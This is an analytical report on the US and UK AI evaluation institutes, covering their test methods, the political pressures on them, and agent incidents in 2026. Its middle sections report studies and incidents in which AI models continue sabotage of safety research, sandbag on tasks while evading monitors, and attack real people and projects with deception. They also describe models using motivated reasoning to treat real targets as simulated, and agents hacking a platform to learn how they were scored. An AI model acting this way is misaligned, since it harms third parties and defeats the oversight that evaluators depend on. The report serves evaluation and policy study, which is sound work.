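### Tests that outsiders can't run

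CAISI hasn't published its PortBench tasks, its hijacking tests or its collections of malicious requests, so nobody outside CAISI can check the results. A developer that does badly on a private test can't show that the test was faulty. CAISI's mission also includes promoting American AI, which gives critics a reason to want evidence they can check.

Secrecy does keep the questions out of training data. V4 Pro did much better on the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, perhaps because it had seen some of those questions, or just because DeepSeek reported the model's strongest subjects. To guard against suspicion that it had also picked benchmarks selectively, CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

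Private tests also can't explain the whole gap, because GLM-5.2 trailed far behind the best American models on two public benchmarks, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. UK AISI's tasks are private too, but CAISI didn't write them, and UK AISI has no mission to promote American companies. The ranking is therefore fairly secure, at least for hacking. The estimate of the overall lag in months is less certain because it depends on which tests CAISI chose and how it weighted them.

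### Safeguards that anyone can remove

A jailbreak score means little for an attacker who has the model's weights and can remove its refusals. The House committees estimated that removing them from GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. The gap between R1-0528's jailbreak score of 94% and GLM-5.2's much better one may therefore make little difference to a determined criminal.

The GLM-5.2 report addresses this objection. CAISI tested only what people could get through prompts, not any version with the refusals removed, and called the results a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. Evaluators would learn more about the danger from criminals by measuring how much work it takes to remove the refusals and how much ability the model keeps afterwards.

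The hijacking results are more useful, because a company that runs its email through an agent has no reason to remove the agent's defences. For that company, the difference between R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 could matter a great deal. Jailbreak scores also matter to a business that offers a chatbot to the public, since its users can't change the weights.

### Political language

The 2025 announcement opened with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praising "American AI" and saying that the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The test results didn't support a warning that broad. They showed that particular DeepSeek models were easy to hijack and jailbreak, which could be true of any country's models, and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, later resisted all the public hijacking attacks.

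The harshest criticism came from Hartford, a developer of open models. *The Demonization of DeepSeek* accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare and pointed out that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. This is a fair objection to the word "dangerous" if readers took it to mean spying. It doesn't refute the hijacking results, because an agent can send a user's password to a criminal without containing a backdoor.

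In the same announcement, NIST explained that the AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish such evaluations and that the weaknesses could put developers, consumers and national security at risk. CAISI's instructions also mention backdoors, but none of its assessments from DeepSeek to Kimi K3 describes a test designed to find one. The tests they do describe could easily miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger.

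The later assessments are more restrained. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American rival and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. NIST's pages on these models include no statement from a minister.

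## How do the institutes test whether a model acts against its instructions?

Most of the published work on whether models act against their instructions comes from Britain. In May 2025, UK AISI was still planning propensity evaluations, which test what a model tends to do unprompted. By the end of November, it had published alignment tests of three Claude models. In July 2026, agents in one of its hacking tests took action against real people and organisations, and the institute had to rethink how it ran such tests.

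### Counting something rare

A propensity test needs many clean runs to show that a model rarely misbehaves, whereas one success in a capability test is enough to prove that a model can do a task. If a model behaves well in all of 100 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 3%, because the upper 95% limit after n clean runs is roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 clean runs. At $10 each, the average cost of UK AISI's long hacking attempts, those runs would cost about $30,000 for one model in one situation.

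A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of runs when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in four runs out of five, testers will measure a rate of 1%. Recognition can also raise the measured rate, because a model that decides the people in a scenario are simulated may do things to them that it wouldn't do to real people. Testers therefore can't assume that the true rate is higher than the measured one.

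Some behaviour takes longer to appear than a test lasts. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before deploying it widely as an agent inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, during monitored internal use.

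### Would a model sabotage safety research?

In November 2025 AISI reported on two released Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and on an unreleased early version of Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it published an update to its methods, which focused on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Companies use models for this research, so a model that secretly sabotaged an experiment could leave a flaw in its successors.

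UK AISI used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which other AI models simulate the test scenario. In one version, each model started partway through a task in which sabotage had already begun, and the testers checked whether it continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview continued in 7% of cases and the other models in 0% to 4%, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. In most of Mythos Preview's cases, its written reasoning didn't match what it then did, which would make the sabotage harder to catch by monitoring that reasoning.

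The 7% measures how often the model continued sabotage, not how often it would start sabotage on its own. The testers also had to check whether models could tell that the earlier steps weren't their own, since a model that notices this has strong reason to suspect it is being tested. Clauday adds that awareness of being tested may have lowered the rates.

This worry isn't limited to Claude models. In November 2026, Kovacs reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI's model had underperformed on safety research tasks, a form of sandbagging, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

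### The incident of July 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a test that compared a new simulated network with an existing one and was not meant to measure propensity. Staff ran seven models on the two networks, 122 times in total. They left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the models' full ability. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations.

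| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive people in the process, but a human maintainer refused the code. The institute shut down every run within an hour of the security alert and found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox, because the agents already had open internet access.

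If the runs had been independent, nine out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate between 11% and 35%. Some agents used material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs weren't fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

UK AISI partly blamed its own test design. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. The worst case in the institute's study of cheating also followed an impossible task. The testers hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because they hadn't thought that models with alignment training needed to be told. No one was monitoring the runs live. But the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

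Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million of the company's own transcripts, which found four incidents in which Claude models had got into real outside systems. That rate is compatible with nine in 43, because most of the transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do anything of the kind. The first pass of the search, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million. All four incidents happened in hacking tests from one outside partner, where a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. A model's propensity to act this way depends on the situation, and it seems to be particularly high when the model has a hard hacking task and an open internet connection.

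Also in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

### Tighter security

After its own incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It resumed most evaluation around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Before resuming, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring each evaluation as it runs, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

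Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access. They also planned extra checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, and an audit of old tests for similar behaviour that had been missed. The institute was already studying such restrictions and monitoring in its research on control protocols.

Restricting internet access may lower agents' scores, but the institute has resumed testing how well the strongest models can hack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. A set-up error had given the model a head start, so the institute hasn't eliminated mistakes in its test environments.

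### Attacks where nobody can get hurt

The safest way to test whether a model will attack outsiders is to simulate the outsiders too. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI used Petri to build hacking tests in which every action, reply and website was simulated. As in the July test, the developer's filters were off, so the results show what the model attempts without them.

GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations (Constantin, 2026). A supply-chain attack targets software that other people rely on, and in these simulations that software lay outside the model's task. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had lower rates (UK AISI, 2026).

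OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion from its own alignment tests, in which Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The two findings are compatible, since a model can improve on average and get worse at one thing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

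A harder problem is that Astra often recognised simulations. When the institute's researchers later reconstructed the July incident, they left out Astra's results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the conclusions. It's therefore unclear how far the 29.2% reflects what the model would do to real people, since it might have attacked partly because it could tell that no real people were involved.

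### Reconstructing the attack

The same doubt applies to Mythos 5, which had described its real targets as simulated and may have attacked them because it sincerely mistook them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by changing the information the model had.

An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating the responses to its commands. Separately, they asked the model directly whether the attack would hurt anyone and whether it was within the rules.

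After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when it continued the task. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly ruled out the attack. Mythos 5 still went ahead in three of 25 samples, which is alarming, but the prohibition stopped it in the other 22, after 16 pieces of evidence had failed to stop it. This supports the institute's view that the missing instructions contributed to the incident. The rule might work even better in the main prompt, where testers would normally put it.

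The other models weren't reliably better. Six of the seven in this experiment, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models, all from Anthropic.

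Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 was the model that most often gave bad reasons for thinking its target was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, though a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest confusion should also produce some mistakes in the other direction.

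Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly concludes that its approach is safe and acceptable. They suspect that alignment training may carry over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without knowing how Anthropic had trained the model. If they're right, interviewing a model about its values won't help much in predicting what it will do late in a long task. Motivated reasoning could also mislead monitors. Anthropic thinks its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

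The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in this experiment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an account of the two investigations, reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated. The institute's researchers think awareness may explain part of the improvement, since Opus 5.5 more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, and models that mention this generally don't attack. The researchers also ran eight models on 100 simulated scenarios they had built, and again found more of this awareness in Anthropic's recent models.

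They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right as a precaution, because Mythos 5 said this about real people and some models say it in ordinary use. But the rate of bad behaviour in a simulation is still not a forecast of the rate in ordinary use.

### American guidance on agents that exceed their orders

The US institute's response deals with incidents, not with propensity tests. In October 2026 it published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices fall into five stages:

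- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and train staff to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work.
- **Respond:** preserve evidence, and shut the activity down.
- **Recover:** strengthen containment before restarting the agents.
- **Report:** coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

Several of the agencies' recommendations address problems that arose in the British experiment. The agencies advise organisations to tell agents exactly what is in scope, limit them to approved network connections where possible, and restrict communication between them. They also advise designing security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes. That is wise, since the experiment suggests that instructions alone won't always restrain agents.

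The guidance brings loss of control into the American programme, whose mission names only cyber, biological and chemical risks as examples. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. This excludes cases where an agent obeys a hijacker's planted command, which the institute studied in earlier work. The action needn't involve hacking, and could be an unauthorised payment or the misuse of physical machinery. The agencies also single out ways for an agent to copy a model's weights, a concern that Britain's RepliBench tests address.

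NIST came to the subject through incident response, though, which the AI Action Plan had assigned to it a year before the July incidents. Slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, which more than 400 people attended, quoted the plan's aim of limiting the damage to critical services if AI systems fail (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST's report on the workshop came out in November and covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The future work it lists includes updating NIST's general guide to cyber incidents and exploring new resources for model developers.

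None of this commits the US institute to measuring how often models go beyond their instructions. Its closest published work is its study of cheating in old hacking and coding tests.

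## Did the priorities follow the politics?

Politics explains some of the institutes' priorities. Politicians decided that the American institute would test Chinese models for censorship and that the British one would have a crime team, and they set both institutes' budgets. Politicians had much less to do with the growth of agent testing, which institutes in several countries took up at about the same time.

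A shift in priorities could also have come from a jump in what AI models can do, from the skills of the staff, or from what developers let the institute test. A mandate can only have caused a shift that came after it. It is also a less likely cause if an institute under a different kind of government made the same shift without one. Neither check is conclusive, because there are few institutes and they copy one another's methods.

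### The British election of 2024

UK AISI kept its research areas when Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024. It had published results on hacking, chemistry and biology, agents and safeguards in May, and all of these were still on its list in October. The institute changed its name and gained a crime team the following February, under the same Labour government.

The crime team looks like a political choice. Staff were already considering the subject, but the government chose to expand work on it. Four months later, the American government dropped sexual abuse images from its institute's mission text. AI was just as good at making such images in both countries, so capability can't explain the difference.

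### What the order to test Chinese models added

The American assessments of Chinese models are the strongest evidence for the political explanation. CAISI's mission, as set out in June 2025, included assessing adversaries' AI. The AI Action Plan repeated this instruction in July, and CAISI published the first assessment in September.

But DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, so a jump in Chinese capability came before the order. UK AISI also tests leading Chinese models for hacking ability, though its mission doesn't single them out. CAISI would probably have tested Chinese models for hacking ability under any president.

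Access alone can't explain the American focus on China. Open-weight models are easier to report on publicly than closed models that companies share in confidence. But the US institute published detailed reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and UK AISI has kept publishing results on American models that it tests under voluntary agreements.

The mandate's clearest effect was that CAISI measured censorship and adoption, which the British tests of Chinese models didn't include. CAISI's published assessments dropped both measurements after December 2025, so even here the mandate better explains why the work started than what the institute later published.

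### Bias, which neither institute had put first

Both governments distanced their institutes from work on bias around the time they renamed them. Britain did so in February 2025, and the US followed in the Action Plan that July.

Britain's Labour government and the Republican administration in the US therefore made similar moves, and Britain moved first. The British announcement came less than four weeks after President Trump's inauguration, so a wish to please his administration may have played a part, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

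The practical effect on testing was small, because neither institute had made bias a priority.

The institutes in Singapore, Japan and Canada continued to work on bias. Politics may be part of the reason, but another is that Singapore and Japan write for companies that sell products to the public. Those products are more likely to make a biased loan decision than to help someone make a nerve agent.

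### Agents, statistics and misbehaviour

Agent testing grew under every government. UK AISI was already testing agents in early 2024. The American institute published its first experiments on agent hijacking in January 2025, the month the presidency changed hands, and later studied cheating and launched an initiative on agent standards. Singapore, South Korea and Japan also began working on agents. The obvious common cause is that agents became good enough to be useful and dangerous.

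Politics did affect how the American institute described this work, but its hijacking research is older than the 2026 initiative's language about American dominance.

Statistical work also continued through the name changes, but it had political support throughout, in both President Biden's order and President Trump's plan. NIST's expertise probably mattered too, since measurement is the agency's main business. In Britain, the work was prompted more by problems the testers themselves had.

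In the second half of 2026, both Britain and the United States became concerned about models acting against their instructions. AI agents had attacked real targets in July, and by October Britain had tightened its test environments and the American agencies had published guidance on such incidents. The two governments disagreed about a good deal that autumn, so the July attacks explain their shared concern better than a common policy does.

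### Alignment research needs a budget

Control and alignment research is harder to explain by either politics or model capabilities. UK AISI announced its work on technical solutions less than four weeks after the government removed "safety" from the institute's name, a change that would suggest less of this work. The American institute faces the same models but has published no comparable programme, so their capabilities alone don't explain the UK's work.

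Differences in staff and money fit the institutes' priorities better than politics does. The British institute had people who wanted to do this research and enough money to hire more. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, the American institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the latter. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, $10 million pays for about 33 people and leaves nothing for computing. An institute of that size has to concentrate on what the White House has explicitly asked for.

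The ratio is only a rough guide. The British government's recent announcements can't confirm it, because the Budget's new £500 million and the £200 million that the Prime Minister's Office mentions from the last Spending Review both cover more than AI testing. The American figure may also leave out help from the rest of NIST and from the security agencies.

Funding is a political decision, so the "staff expertise" explanation isn't fully separate from the political one. In May 2025, before the renaming, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that a draft announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Axios suggested watching the resources the administration put into NIST instead. The institute had narrowly escaped major cuts earlier that year, and the administration was proposing to shrink NIST's budget.

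| Shift | What came first | Did an institute under different politics do the same? | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing Chinese models for hacking | Better Chinese models, then the US order | Yes, the UK | Capability |
| Testing Chinese models for censorship | The US order | Not in the British tests | Mandate |
| Moving away from bias | Political announcements | Yes, both the UK and the US | Politics, with little effect on tests |
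| British crime team | Some existing work, then the ministers' decision | No, the US narrowed its list | Mandate |
| Agent testing | Better agents | Yes, in Asia too | Capability |
| Statistics | Testers' problems and NIST's existing role | Yes | Expertise |
| Control and alignment | Safety-case work in 2024 | Canada helps fund it | Staff and money |
| Response to agents' misconduct | The incidents of July 2026 | Yes | Capability |

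### Three heads in four months

The administration hired a director for the American institute in April 2026 and fired that person within days, according to ABC News. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 July that the next director, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the institute still had no permanent director in November.

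CAISI's published work changed little when its directors changed, which suggests that they did not set its research priorities. It published assessments of Chinese models before Fall arrived, three days before the resignation was confirmed, and three days after. Either the staff were continuing an existing programme or the instructions came from above the director.

### What the institute stopped publishing

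In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described press accounts saying that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November, the Associated Press was writing that the institute had "stopped publishing its research".

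That can't be literally true. CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. In October it published incident guidance with two security agencies, and on 24 November, after the Associated Press story, it released its draft guide to measuring uplift.

The June instruction most likely covered results on the leading American models. It would have had less reason to cover evaluations of Chinese models, which the Action Plan had asked to have published, or guidance on methods, which reveals nothing about any company's product. This reading would also explain why Congress was asking about missing reports in August, only weeks after two assessments of Chinese models.

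The GLM-5.2 report does not fit this reading well, because it came out five weeks after the news of the instruction and still gave scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by name. The Kimi K3 report, published six days later, did not name the American models. Officials may have enforced the instruction more strictly after the first report, but the second was a joint publication with UK AISI, which often avoids naming models, so the change may be unrelated to the instruction. The instruction also does not explain why no further assessments of Chinese models followed in the autumn.

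The institute may also have stopped publishing reports on American models before June. Its detailed reports on them date from late 2024, and CAISI's later assessments mostly used American models for comparison.

An administration needs only a day to change what an institute publishes, but much longer to change what its staff know how to study. A list of publications from 2026 will therefore make American priorities look more political, and probably more focused on China, than the work behind them.

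### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It didn't release the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were calling the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc".

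CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

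The institutes keep their test questions secret, with good reason. Keeping the list of subjects secret is harder to defend, because without the list outsiders can't check whether the government is asking companies for the cyber, biological and chemical tests in the institute's mission or for something else.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats. They wrote to the White House science adviser and the head of its task force on super intelligence (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

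### Reporting to the White House

The most serious claim about independence comes from two former officials, who told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the institute.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings on cyberattacks or biological weapons to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do this work. She and Nicholas Garcia had already argued for a more radical remedy in the federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They think recent Supreme Court decisions will erode the independence of federal agencies generally. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would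 accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, so that companies could not pick their own. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund it.

Defenders of the new arrangement expect the institute to gain prominence and perhaps money. That is a reasonable hope for an institute with $10 million a year, no permanent director and a parent agency facing cuts. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. A finding that reaches the president's staff may do more good than a better one that only appears in a NIST report.

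The institute was also less independent to begin with than critics imply. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary is in the president's cabinet and used the first DeepSeek report to warn against foreign AI.

Britain also moved its institute closer to the head of government. UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, and four months later its directors wrote directly to the Prime Minister. Critics of the American arrangement would need to explain why the British one is acceptable. Part of the explanation is that Britain announced the transfer and published the letter. The American arrangement is informal and known only through anonymous sources, so if a White House office asked for a change to a CAISSI report, there would be no public record of the request.

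There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. So far there is only evidence that some reports weren't published, which may be almost as bad for readers who depend on them.

### When Washington controls British access

UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill for its most important material, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. In September 2026, the institute found that it also depended on the goodwill of the American government.

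*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts the dispute as Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

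The White House reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The 17 days without access match the time from the first press report of the request to the report of its reversal. The gap had started earlier for Anthropic's model.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the White House decides who may see a model, a developer's refusal to give access is partly a political act, in this case by a foreign government. This weakens "what developers allow" as an explanation separate from politics.

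The dispute affected which models UK AISI could test and when, but there is no sign that it changed the institute's research topics. The institute kept studying hacking and alignment, and published its paper on safe development practices the day after the reported reversal.

The office behind the request has since changed directors. *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that the Pentagon's chief information officer would replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director. The problem with relying on goodwill is that British access could improve or worsen under the new director.

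### Would a law help?

*The House* magazine asked in October whether UK AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew (Taylor 2026, in *The UK's AI Security Institute*). Giving the institute a statutory role could close the gaps that the Commons business committee found in the voluntary system, such as the lack of guaranteed early access.

A law requiring models to be tested before their release in Britain might have done little in September, though. It would have worked only if the company wanted to release its model there, and Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to a group of American organisations. If the White House had told companies to refuse testing, they would have had to break British law or go against the White House's wishes.

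Compulsion could also reduce the cooperation the institute gets now. Parliament could require a company to hand over a model, but it would struggle to require the close help that OpenAI gave British testers in 2025. This objection is weaker now that companies have shown they will withdraw voluntary access at another government's request.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of AI auditors, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and develop ways to verify what AI agents do. They acknowledge that helping to build an auditing industry would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. They also warn the institute against becoming a research funder, though it already funds some research through the Alignment Project.

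Americans are having a similar argument. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The administration has mostly preferred voluntary promises, and in September President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing". But its task force said in October that developers must report security incidents.

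### When the institute influences the politicians

In Britain, the research has also influenced politics. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that other governments became very interested in working with UK AISI after it showed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall then presented AI security as something Britain could lead on with countries such as France, Germany and Canada.

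In a speech on 22 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to work towards standards for AI development. The speech probably explains why UK AISI's paper on development practices came out in October and why it addresses companies. It doesn't explain the paper's subject, since the institute was already studying risks inside AI companies.

In the letter of 29 November, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, went further. They told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They believed, while "highly uncertain", that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once the acceleration was under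 way.

The next day, Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He also called for international agreement on four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the wrong hands. The Prime Minister's Office also offered to share the institute's expertise with other countries. A statutory role would provide independent checks, but Burnham only asked companies to cooperate.

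Burnham faced other pressure besides the letter. An AI-assisted cyberattack had just forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and he said there had been more such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times. He also chose to publish the letter, which supported his plans for Britain's G20 presidency. A better test of the institute's independence will come when its directors write something the Prime Minister would rather not publish.
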